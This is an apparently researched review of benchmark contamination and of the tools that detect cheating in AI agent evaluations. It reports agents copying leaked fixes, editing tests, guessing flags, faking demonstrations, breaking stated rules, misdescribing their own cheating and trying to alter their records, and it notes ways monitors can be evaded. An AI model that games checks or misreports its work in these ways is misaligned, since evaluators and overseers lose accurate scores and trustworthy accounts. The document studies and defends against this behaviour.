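OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation for a different reason. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. The faults included overly strict tests, incomplete instructions and tests that let unfinished work pass. This estimate neither confirms nor refutes the earlier evidence that models remember few of the tasks.

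Some developers still use these benchmarks but filter out suspicious tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic does this for SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. According to *Section 6*, pass rates on SWE-bench stayed stable and Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead however strict the filter was. This makes it less likely that memorised fixes explain its lead, if the filter can recognise them. The filter may miss cases where a model memorised the idea of a fix but wrote different code, as Wu and colleagues point out, and may flag cases where a model worked out the matching code itself.

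*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in distributed computer systems, checked for memorisation by comparing 204 successful patches with the official fixes. Of these, 44 had no line in common with the official fix, and most of the others overlapped with it only partially. Its developers found no strong evidence of memorisation but acknowledge that the comparison cannot rule it out.

### Why a negative result does not clear a model

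A model can learn from test items without being able to recite them. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) trained small models on known test items, then applied an output-only test that asks the same question 50 times and treats nearly identical answers as a sign of memorization. After light training on ten copies of each item from school mathematics problems, the largest model still gave varied answers, and the test was right only 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A test based on perplexity was right 78% of the time. With only one copy of each item, the output-only test stayed close to chance on all three benchmarks, even after full training.

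Sela's models had at most 410 million parameters, and larger models generally memorise more. The comparison is still discouraging for anyone auditing a closed model, because the more sensitive test requires probabilities that the developer usually withholds. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) reports a more promising method. Showing a model a few examples from a dataset usually makes it more confident about other items in that dataset, but may make it less confident if it has already trained on the dataset. The method clearly separated seen from unseen datasets in the paper's experiments, but it also relies on measuring the model's confidence.

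Later training can also remove the signs of exposure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but when Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had built by training it further, the new model finished only 2.6%. The new model may still have benefited from its predecessor's exposure, though Anand's results do not establish this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence from a controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained models on test questions and checked them with ten detection methods. Further training weakened the signals, but much of the inflated score remained.

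*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes tests that ask models to complete rows or other parts of well-known tables. All the models failed almost completely on "adult" and "titanic", two datasets so widely available that the models had very probably seen them. A model that fails these tests on the lender's public loan records may therefore still have learned which borrowers defaulted.

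A negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean if the detection test often misses contamination. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that a model trained on the test data, and uses a detection test that flags 30% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones. A positive result raises the probability of contamination to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 90%, while a negative result lowers it only from 60% to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.38), or about 53%.

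## Answers found during the run and whether the score depended on them

An agent can find a test's answers during the run even if its model hasn't memorized them. The answers may be on the open web or in material left in the agent's environment, such as version history and configuration files. CAISI saw agents use both sources. A preflight check can remove the leftover material but not the copies on the web, so the evaluator also has to restrict what the agent can open, or record what it opens and check the record afterwards.

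### Agents that found the test itself

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "search-time contamination" in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study of three search agents made by Perplexity. The agents answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, and from SimpleQA and GPQA. Han and colleagues logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if a source's web address contained both the benchmark's name and "huggingface". Hugging Face is a site where researchers share models and datasets.

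Each agent retrieved such a copy on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA questions. The publishers of HLE and GPQA had put access controls on their datasets, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed. In one run, an agent compared its own answer with the one in an open copy of HLE and submitted the one from the copy.

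On HLE, one agent was over 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest, but on GPQA the agents did no better on the contaminated questions. Neither comparison is reliable, because the contaminated questions may be easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

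If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole of HLE is about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points. This estimate is probably too low, because checking web addresses misses copies on other sites. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could search only pages dated before the benchmark's release. Some of the excluded pages may have contained answers, but others may have been ordinary sources. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's previews.

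In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three events: the search results include a link to a benchmark or exam site, the agent opens a page with the text of the question, or it opens a page with both the question and its answer. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. The agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) on MedQA, which comes from the US licensing exam.

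The agent did better on questions with a suspicious link in four benchmarks and worse in the other two, so links alone did not reliably help. Finding the answer did help. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on about 95% of the questions where it had found the answer, compared with 87% overall.

This study reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but much of that gap probably comes from differences in question difficulty. The figure appears to be based on 149 HLE questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious link. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which can add at most two points to its score. Contamination could have added a little more, because the detector may have missed a few answers (it caught 83% in a set that people had checked) and pages with the question's text might help slightly.

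For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's commercial agent Gemini Deep Research opened web pages that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so seeing the answers can have added only about two points.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent can answer only by searching the web persistently. Since searching is the task, a lookup isn't suspicious in itself, and an auditor has to identify the runs where the answer came from a leak of the benchmark.

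In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system flagged answers that the old one had missed. The system flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in a configuration where a coordinating agent delegates the searching to other agents. Anthropic added the leaking sources to its blocklist and reran the 11 questions. The model got 8 of them right again, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

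The same check on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also flagged 11 answers, of which 5 were still right after the rerun, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. Across the two models, 13 of 22 flagged answers were still right. The sample is small, and because agents vary from one attempt to the next, a correct rerun does not prove that the first attempt would have succeeded without the leak. Still, many of the flagged answers probably did not depend on a leak.

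### Fixes left in the version history

In a SWE-bench task, the agent gets a copy of a project as it was just before someone fixed a bug. If that copy also includes the project's later history, it contains the official fix, as Poolside found with SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-bench's code for removing the later history missed some of it. In a discussion on Hacker News, a member of the SWE-bench team called the error "simply a classic bug" and said the team had patched it. Another member said the leak had taken so long to surface because only recent models seemed to exploit it.

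After a benchmark is repaired, evaluators may still use flawed copies they downloaded earlier. IQuestLab first reported that its model IQuest-Coder-V1 had solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, explains that IQuestLab had used outdated environment images (saved copies of the whole set-up) in which the model could read future changes to the code. The score was 76.2% with the official environment. The difference equals 26 of the 500 tasks, though some of it may be chance, since scores vary a little between runs. The review does not suggest that IQuestLab knew of the leak when it published the first score. Checking the version of the images before the run would have prevented the error.

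The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two of Poolside's coding models, found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used allowed this kind of shortcut, through either the version history or a web search. Poolside removed the history from the affected images and sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. A judging model and human reviewers then found no significant reward hacking in the reported runs.

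### Cursor's sealed rerun

The largest measured effect comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history.

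A leftover can also lead an agent to the answer without containing it. In one task from the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent had to fix a bug in the program jq. It first tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its environment. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

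Cursor then repeated the evaluation in a sealed environment. Before each run, its software deleted the project's history and started a new one with a single entry. It restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programmers install software.

| Benchmark | Model (effort setting) | Open | Sealed | Drop in points |
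|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

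The seal changed the gaps between models as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it cut Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 from 13.4 points to 7.6.

Cursor competes with Anthropic, so it has a reason to publish bad news about Claude, but its audit also reports bad results for its own model, Composer. On SWE-bench Pro, Composer lost more than Opus did and fell from 12.4 points behind it to 19.0, and Cursor no longer treats Composer's ordinary score there as reliable. A second commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Jain uses the results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, and Cursor has one, CursorBench, which outsiders can't inspect.

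Independent evidence supports the main finding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Without access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them.

Jain's claim that newer models do this far more often is less well supported. It fits the three versions of Opus that Cursor tested at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the drop in score grew from 0.3 points to 4.3 and then 9.1. It does not fit the GPT models, as Jain acknowledges. It also does not fit Claude Opus 5, which is newer than all of these. Dan and colleagues found that Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs with the network open. The instructions may matter as much as the model, because Cursor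 saw more attempts when it told agents to keep working without stopping.

### Does sealing also remove legitimate help?

Cursor's seal, like CAISI's offline runs, removes access to online manuals. It also removes the project's earlier history, which often explains why code looks the way it does. Some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore come from working without ordinary references, so the drop is not a clean measure of contamination.

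Evaluators can let the agent keep part of this help. The research organisation Epoch AI also blocks the network, but it removes only the history that came after the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. This seems better than deleting the whole history, at least when the benchmark is supposed to imitate normal work.

Some evidence suggests that legitimate help added little to scores on these tasks. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark, although the seal removed its access to the same manuals and early history. But Opus 4.6 may have seldom looked anything up, in which case its result is weak evidence about a model that does. Cursor could measure the effect of legitimate help by adding a third condition, with the history up to the bug report and an offline copy of the manuals, and comparing that score with the fully sealed one.

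An error in the other direction is also possible. The sealed scores are too high if some agents still found fixes through a package registry, which may offer later versions of the project under repair. CAISI has seen an agent use this route, and Jain calls the restriction a "best-effort control".

Dan and colleagues block this route by letting the agent connect only to the language model that runs it. Their experience suggests that evaluations that restrict network access should also score the submitted changes in a clean copy of the environment. When agents could not download a piece of software, some made a fake version in their workspace. The tests passed there with the fake in place, but failed in a fresh container because the fake was not part of the submitted changes.

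### Most of the copied fixes were unnecessary

Cursor's own rerun shows that its 63% figure is not the share of Opus 4.8's successes that were false.

Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of 731 tasks, or about 637, in the open environment. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of these, it solved about 401 tasks with retrieval and 236 without. Had all 401 depended on the retrieved fix, its score in the sealed environment would have been 236/731, or 32%. It was 73.0%, or about 534 tasks. That is a net drop of 103 tasks, roughly a quarter of the 401. The model could apparently have solved most of the rest without the fix it looked up.

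This estimate depends on the auditor's labels, for which Jain gives no error rate, and assumes that the seal mattered only in runs where the model had retrieved a fix. Still, it is close to the result from Dan and colleagues, where 114 of the 351 copied solutions (32%) failed once GitHub was blocked.

The 32% is probably a little high, because all 351 tasks were ones the model had passed the first time. If it solves each of them in 90% of attempts, it would fail about 35 on a second attempt by chance, even with nothing blocked. Rerunning every task and counting the changes in both directions would allow for this. Dan and colleagues cite another group's repair of the same benchmark where this was possible. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal,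 so chance can explain only a small part of the drop.

None of these methods gives a completely fair comparison, because exposed and unexposed questions may differ in difficulty, and blocking a source may remove other useful material along with the answer. An auditor can instead leave the source in place and change only the answer.

### AcquaBench

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) do this with a benchmark called AcquaBench. Its questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each agent attempts every question under three conditions.

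- **CLEAN.** The agent has only the passages that the benchmark means it to have.
- **GOLD.** One of the sources the agent can find also contains a sentence stating the correct answer.
- **SHAM.** The same source contains the same sentence, but with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

Let *Y* be 1 if the agent answers correctly and 0 if it does not, with the condition as a superscript, and let E stand for the average over all questions. Luo and Peng calculate two contrasts:

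Δ_GC = E[*Y*^GOLD − *Y*^CLEAN]

Δ_GS = E[*Y*^GOLD − *Y*^SHAM]

The first contrast measures how much the available answer raises the score. It can't show why the score rose, because the extra sentence might help in some other way, such as by drawing the agent's attention to the right passage. The second contrast compares the GOLD and SHAM sentences, which would draw attention equally well, so any difference in score must come from the answer itself.

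Three invented agents, each with 100 questions, show how the contrasts behave.

| Agent | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | Δ_GC | Δ_GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 60 unaided; copies the planted answer on a random 40% of questions | 60 | 76 | 36 | 16 | 40 |
| Solves 90 unaided; copies equally often | 90 | 94 | 54 | 4 | 40 |
| Solves 60 unaided; never copies, but the sentence leads it to the right passage on 10 more | 60 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 |

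In the first row, the agent gets the 40 copied questions right under GOLD, plus 60% of the other 60, for a score of 76. Under SHAM it gets the 40 copied questions wrong and scores 36 from the others. So Δ_GS equals the share of questions on which the agent copied, and Δ_GC is the number of points that copying added. The second agent copies just as often but gains only 4 points, because it already knew most of the answers. An auditor needs Δ_GC to know how inflated a score is. For the third agent, Δ_GS is zero, and the 10-point gain had nothing to do with the planted answer.

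Luo and Peng tested three open models on 135 questions. Each model could reach the sources through four kinds of interface (document search, a tool, a memory store and messages from another agent), which gives 540 results per condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | Δ_GC | Δ_GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 23.9 |
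| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 19.1 |

All of these differences are too large to be chance. The models used the planted answers, and wrong ones misled them. From a baseline of 53 points, the Llama model gained 18 of a possible 47 when the planted answers were correct and lost 8 when they were wrong. Ignoring any other effect of the extra sentence, it followed the planted answer on about 38% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 15% of those it would have got right. It seems to have relied on the planted answer mostly for questions it could not otherwise answer correctly.

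The planted sentences may have been unusually easy to notice because they appeared in short documents that repeated the question's wording. Luo and Peng removed these features and repeated the test with the Llama model, using document search only. The model scored 40.7% under CLEAN, 63.0% under GOLD and 38.5% under SHAM, so its score was still 24.5 points higher when the planted answer was right than when it was wrong.

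Exposure also hid a difference between models, which tends to happen when a stronger and a weaker model have access to the same leak. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5.0 points under CLEAN but trailed it by 0.6 points under GOLD, which is effectively a tie.

### When the answer is in two places

Luo and Peng also tested a simple detector. For each source the agent saw, the detector measures what share of the question's words and what share of the agent's answer appear in the source, then multiplies the two. The run's score is the highest result from any source. For example, a page with 9 of the question's 10 words and the whole answer scores 0.9. When the planted sentence stated the answer outright, the detector scored a run that used the planted answer higher than a run that succeeded honestly about 93–97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

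They then split the answer between two sources. One question asks who a film is dedicated to. In the first source, the person was identified only by a meaningless code, and in the second, the code was matched to Sam Phillips. The agent combined the two and answered correctly, although neither source would have been enough on its own.

On 36 questions of this kind, the Llama model still scored 11.8 points higher with correct planted answers than with wrong ones, and the larger Qwen model scored 14.6 points higher. The detector's success rate fell to 38% and 14%, well below guessing. It now gave the contaminated runs lower scores than the honest ones, because an honest agent often finds a single passage containing both the question's words and the answer.

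The detector failed partly because Luo and Peng kept a split answer only if neither source would score above 0.25, which limited the test to cases the detector was bound to miss. The more useful result is that the agents combined the pieces, so an auditor who checks one page at a time for the answer will miss some runs that depended on what the agent found.

A leaked answer can lower the score of an agent that depends on it. In a third variant, which used another name for the correct answer, the larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower than under CLEAN, possibly because it copied the other name and the grader did not accept it.

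All of AcquaBench's questions come from one dataset, and the method of planting answers favoured questions with short answers. The four interfaces searched the same store of documents, so they are not four independent tests. The largest model has 32 billion parameters and is far weaker than the agents in Cursor's audit. A stronger agent might check a planted answer against other sources and reject a wrong one, which would raise its SHAM score and shrink Δ_GS. Because Luo and Peng planted the answers, the experiment also can't measure how often agents find them in ordinary evaluations.

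The design would be harder to use on software tasks, where most of the large effects in this area have been found. Writing a plausible wrong fix is harder than replacing one person's name with another, and an agent that can run the project's tests may discover that the fix doesn't work and go back to solving the bug itself.

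## Finding shortcuts in transcripts

An audit like Cursor's depends on a model that reads hundreds of transcripts and labels the shortcuts, so someone has to check how well the model does this. People could read the transcripts themselves, but it would be slow. Most of the 6,390 transcripts that AISI analysed from its cybersecurity tasks contained between 100 and 800 messages. People who read only a few would probably miss a rare shortcut, so evaluators usually have a model read everything and people check what it flags. Evaluators also have to store the transcripts out of the agents' reach, because agents have tried to find ways to alter their own records, as the research group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

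### How CAISI built its reviewer

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what the reviewing model receives for each run.

- **A rubric for that benchmark.** It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag, and an "other" category for anything new. A separate label marks cheating that led directly to a successful solution.
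- **The full transcript.**
- **The original score and the intended solution.** For SWE-bench Verified the solution is the official fix, and for Cybench it is a walkthrough or a working reference attack.

Three different models review each transcript. Each returns any categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages for each category. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. For example, a detection with confidences of 8, 6 and 2 would count because the average is 5.3.

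CAISI began with AI reviewers that deliberately flagged too much. They might flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. This is a sensible start because a person can discard a false alarm but will probably never see a run that the reviewers missed. People read the flagged transcripts, revised the rubric and kept their labels for testing later versions. When the three reviewer models disagreed, the cause was often an unclear rule.

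Missing context caused many of the early mistakes. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. They also mistook honest solutions to hacking challenges for shortcuts, because challenge authors hide flags in all sorts of places. The walkthroughs made the reviewers much more reliable, and clearer task instructions also reduced false alarms.

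People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so false alarms are unlikely to have inflated its figures. They did not read every transcript that the reviewers had cleared, and CAISI calls its rates lower bounds. AISI estimated how much cheating its monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. This estimate may be too low, because people tend to find the obvious examples.

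AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut either. A reviewer therefore has to judge what the agent opened, ran and submitted, and treat the agent's own account as weak evidence.

### CAISI's successes and failed attempts

CAISI ran its reviewer on old transcripts from three benchmarks. The percentages below are shares of all logs, including runs that failed.

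| Benchmark | Successful shortcuts | Share of logs | Attempts that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% | All 14 models guessed flags on at least one task |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code: o3 twice | 0.1% | Five models edited the tests, o4-mini most often |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code only for the test cases: o4-mini on five tasks | 0.2% | |
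| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Causing the required effect without the specified vulnerability: several models | 4.8% | At least seven models weakened their local copy of the target |

Some models guessed flags in most of their Cybench runs, but only four runs on the benchmark succeeded by cheating. Counting attempts together with successes would therefore have produced a very high cheating rate.

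The successes are too few to rank the models. NIST notes that GPT-5 found flags online more often than o3, but GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once, and the models did not all have the same number of runs. The 4.8% figure for CVE-Bench reflects the benchmark more than the models. Several models found the same loopholes in at least three of the 15 tasks, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the 4.8%.

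### Searching across runs with Meerkat

CAISI's reviewers read one transcript at a time, but some shortcuts show up only when transcripts are compared. Suppose 30 separate runs of the lender's task all submit a classifier with the same oddly precise cut-off, 0.4137, and none of them calculates it. One run might have reached that number by a lucky guess, but 30 matching runs suggest a common source, such as a note that an earlier run left in shared storage. The transcript of the run that wrote the note may not look suspicious either, because keeping notes is normal.

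*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes how Meerkat, the tool DebugML used for its Terminal-Bench findings, searches for such patterns.

1. It converts each transcript into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar transcripts get similar numbers.
2. It groups the transcripts into clusters, with smaller clusters inside larger ones.
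3. It gives an agent the transcripts, the clusters and a rule in ordinary language, such as "the agent must not use leaked answers". The agent can skip clusters that look harmless, compare similar runs and read the suspicious ones closely.
4. The agent names sets of transcripts that together break the rule, scores each transcript for how likely it is to belong to such a set, and gives a verdict on the whole collection.

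The advantage was clearest in a test of misuse, where an attacker had split a harmful project into six innocent-looking requests hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 if all the attacker's transcripts are ranked first. In the hardest biology version, a reviewer that read one transcript at a time scored close to zero. Meerkat scored 0.142, which is much better but still far from reliable.

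Meerkat's advantage was smaller for reward hacking. Stein and colleagues made collections of 10 to 100 transcripts, some containing a few coding runs in which the agent had exploited the tests. Meerkat consistently beat the single-transcript reviewer, but that reviewer did fairly well, presumably because an agent that exploits a test usually does so within one run. An agent that searched the same collections without clusters often failed, especially on the larger ones. The clusters seem to matter mainly because they help the searching agent decide where to look.

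If one Meerkat search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the transcripts are clean. On a hard misuse case, the search did better than chance in only 10% of attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. An adversary who knew the embedding model could also add text to related transcripts to scatter them across clusters. Scattering them this way cut average precision from 0.10 to 0.01.

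On real evaluations, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), spread over 13 tasks and four models. It also found the answers in ForgeCode's instruction files. On BountyBench, another security benchmark, it found an agent that lacked the software it needed and built a fake demonstration, which passed the grader without touching the vulnerable program. Stein and colleagues confirmed the incidents by hand, but nobody has labelled all of these transcripts, so the number of incidents Meerkat missed is unknown.

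### Dreadnode's study of 22 models

The US company Dreadnode reported a much higher figure in July 2026. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, making 1,518 runs. The agents had tools to search the web and read pages.

The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from configuration files. The severe prompt listed prohibited actions, told the agent that the evaluators were monitoring it, and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag.

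The audit had four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, a simple program searched for telltale patterns, such as a web query containing the name of the original competition, the model rechecked cases where the two results differed, and a person settled those that remained. Kouremetis and colleagues added the program because the model tended to miss signs of shortcuts in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. The results exclude 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without trying, which leaves 1,495.

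| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Clean passes | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Clean passes as a share of runs | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. The instructions greatly reduced cheating, though eight models still had passes with signs of cheating under the severe prompt. Runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed its own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 29 under the standard prompt and to 20 under the severe one. In seven runs under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

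Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. The highest figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks at baseline, but only two without cheating. Under the standard prompt, the same model passed nine tasks cleanly, so it could apparently have solved most of the tasks without cheating. The fivefold figure is therefore much too high as a measure of how much the score depended on cheating.

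The same is true across all the models. At baseline, the pass rate was 41.5% and the clean pass rate was 26.1%, and Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. Under the severe prompt, the clean pass rate was 34.4%, only about 7 points below the baseline pass rate. This 7-point gap is a better estimate of how much cheating added, although the prompts may have changed how the models worked in other ways.

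Results for single models are noisy because each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Even when a model cheated under neither of two prompts, its outcome on a task differed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer. They also say that the instructions have no measurable downside, but that may not hold for the severe prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes under the standard prompt and 14 under the severe one. With 22 models, one drop of that size could be chance, but the comparison is worth repeating before evaluators adopt the harsher wording.

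### Why 37.1% and 0.3% can both be right

CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, compared with Dreadnode's 37.1%. Part of the difference is that CAISI divided by all logs, while Dreadnode divided by passes only. The 78 passes Dreadnode counted are 15.4% of all its baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference. CAISI counted a run only if the cheating led to the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any successful run that showed a sign of cheating, including a web search that named the challenge, even if the agent found no walkthrough. Their figure is therefore closer to a rate of attempted cheating among successful runs, while CAISI's is a cautious count of solutions obtained by cheating.

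The agents also used different tools and models. CAISI's agents had to fetch web pages with general-purpose commands, whereas Dreadnode's had a search tool. CAISI's logs included models as old as GPT-4o, and only o3 and GPT-5 found flags online. Dreadnode's models were mostly from 2026. DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies, and neither study found it using an online solution.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have had lower rates because their prompts already discouraged cheating. This does not explain CAISI's result on Cybench, where the prompt had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

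Neither study shows how much each difference contributed. Running CAISI's reviewer on Dreadnode's transcripts would at least separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the agents' behaviour. The rates may also soon be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

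### Transcripts with known answers

To measure how often a reviewer misses shortcuts, an evaluator needs transcripts known to contain them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) supplies these by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass. For example, the instructions might require a function to round 2.5 up to 3 while the test accepts only 2. An agent that follows the instructions will fail, so the evaluator knows that any pass came from a shortcut without having to interpret the transcript. A reviewer that flags 180 out of 200 such passes has missed 10% of them.

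That 90% would apply only to agents exploiting tests and would be a poor guide to answers copied from the web. The shortcuts may also be unusually blatant, because the agent has no honest way to pass. A failed run can't be assumed honest, since the agent may have tried to cheat without success, so the evaluator needs a separate set of honest runs to measure false alarms.

Models' cheating rates on impossible tasks do not carry over to ordinary tasks. *ImpossibleBench* reports that stronger models generally cheat more, but AISI and Dreadnode found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in their cybersecurity tasks.

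TRACE, a dataset from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), covers a wider range of shortcuts. Its developers prompted a coding agent to generate transcripts that contain reward hacks, and people verified them. In some, a trusting user accepts the agent's work, which could mislead a reviewer into accepting it too. In the tests, the reviewer compares transcripts instead of judging each one alone. As with other planted faults, a reviewer may do worse on shortcuts that agents invent on their own.

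An evaluator can also plant shortcuts in real transcripts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for runs that reach the right answer without doing the work. Most of the cases it found were fabrications, meaning the correct value appeared neither in anything the agent had read nor in the output of any code it had run. To test the detector, the researchers inserted the correct value into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing supported the value, and only 2 of 45 in which executed code had produced it. The researchers also checked all 63 positive verdicts for two of the models by hand and confirmed them all.

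These are good results for one kind of shortcut, but the detector could not always reach a verdict. It found shortcuts in 25 of Gemini's 97 runs (25.8%) and gave no verdict on 28. Excluding those 28 raises the rate to 25/69 (36.2%). If all 28 involved shortcuts, the rate would be 53/97 (54.6%). An audit should therefore report unresolved runs separately and not count them as clean.

### When most flags are false alarms

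*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) is a pilot study that tested several models as reviewers of transcripts METR's staff had labelled by hand. With the threshold set so that the reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best of them caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). The study appears to be the source of news reports in November 2026 warning that AI auditors would swamp human reviewers with false alarms.

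OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that auditors detect about 98% of reward hacking but raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of their flags are correct. Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. With a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, this ratio would arise if about 3% of runs involved misconduct.

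A less careful reviewer does much worse. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs are contaminated, and a reviewer catches 98% of them but also flags 10% of clean runs. It will catch 196 of the 200 contaminated runs and wrongly flag 980 of the 9,800 clean ones, so only one in six of its 1,176 flags will be correct.

The same reviewer can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how common contamination is.

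| Contaminated runs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.3%) | 29 | 997 | 3% |
| 200 (2%) | 196 | 980 | 17% |
| 3,300 (33%) | 3,234 | 670 | 83% |

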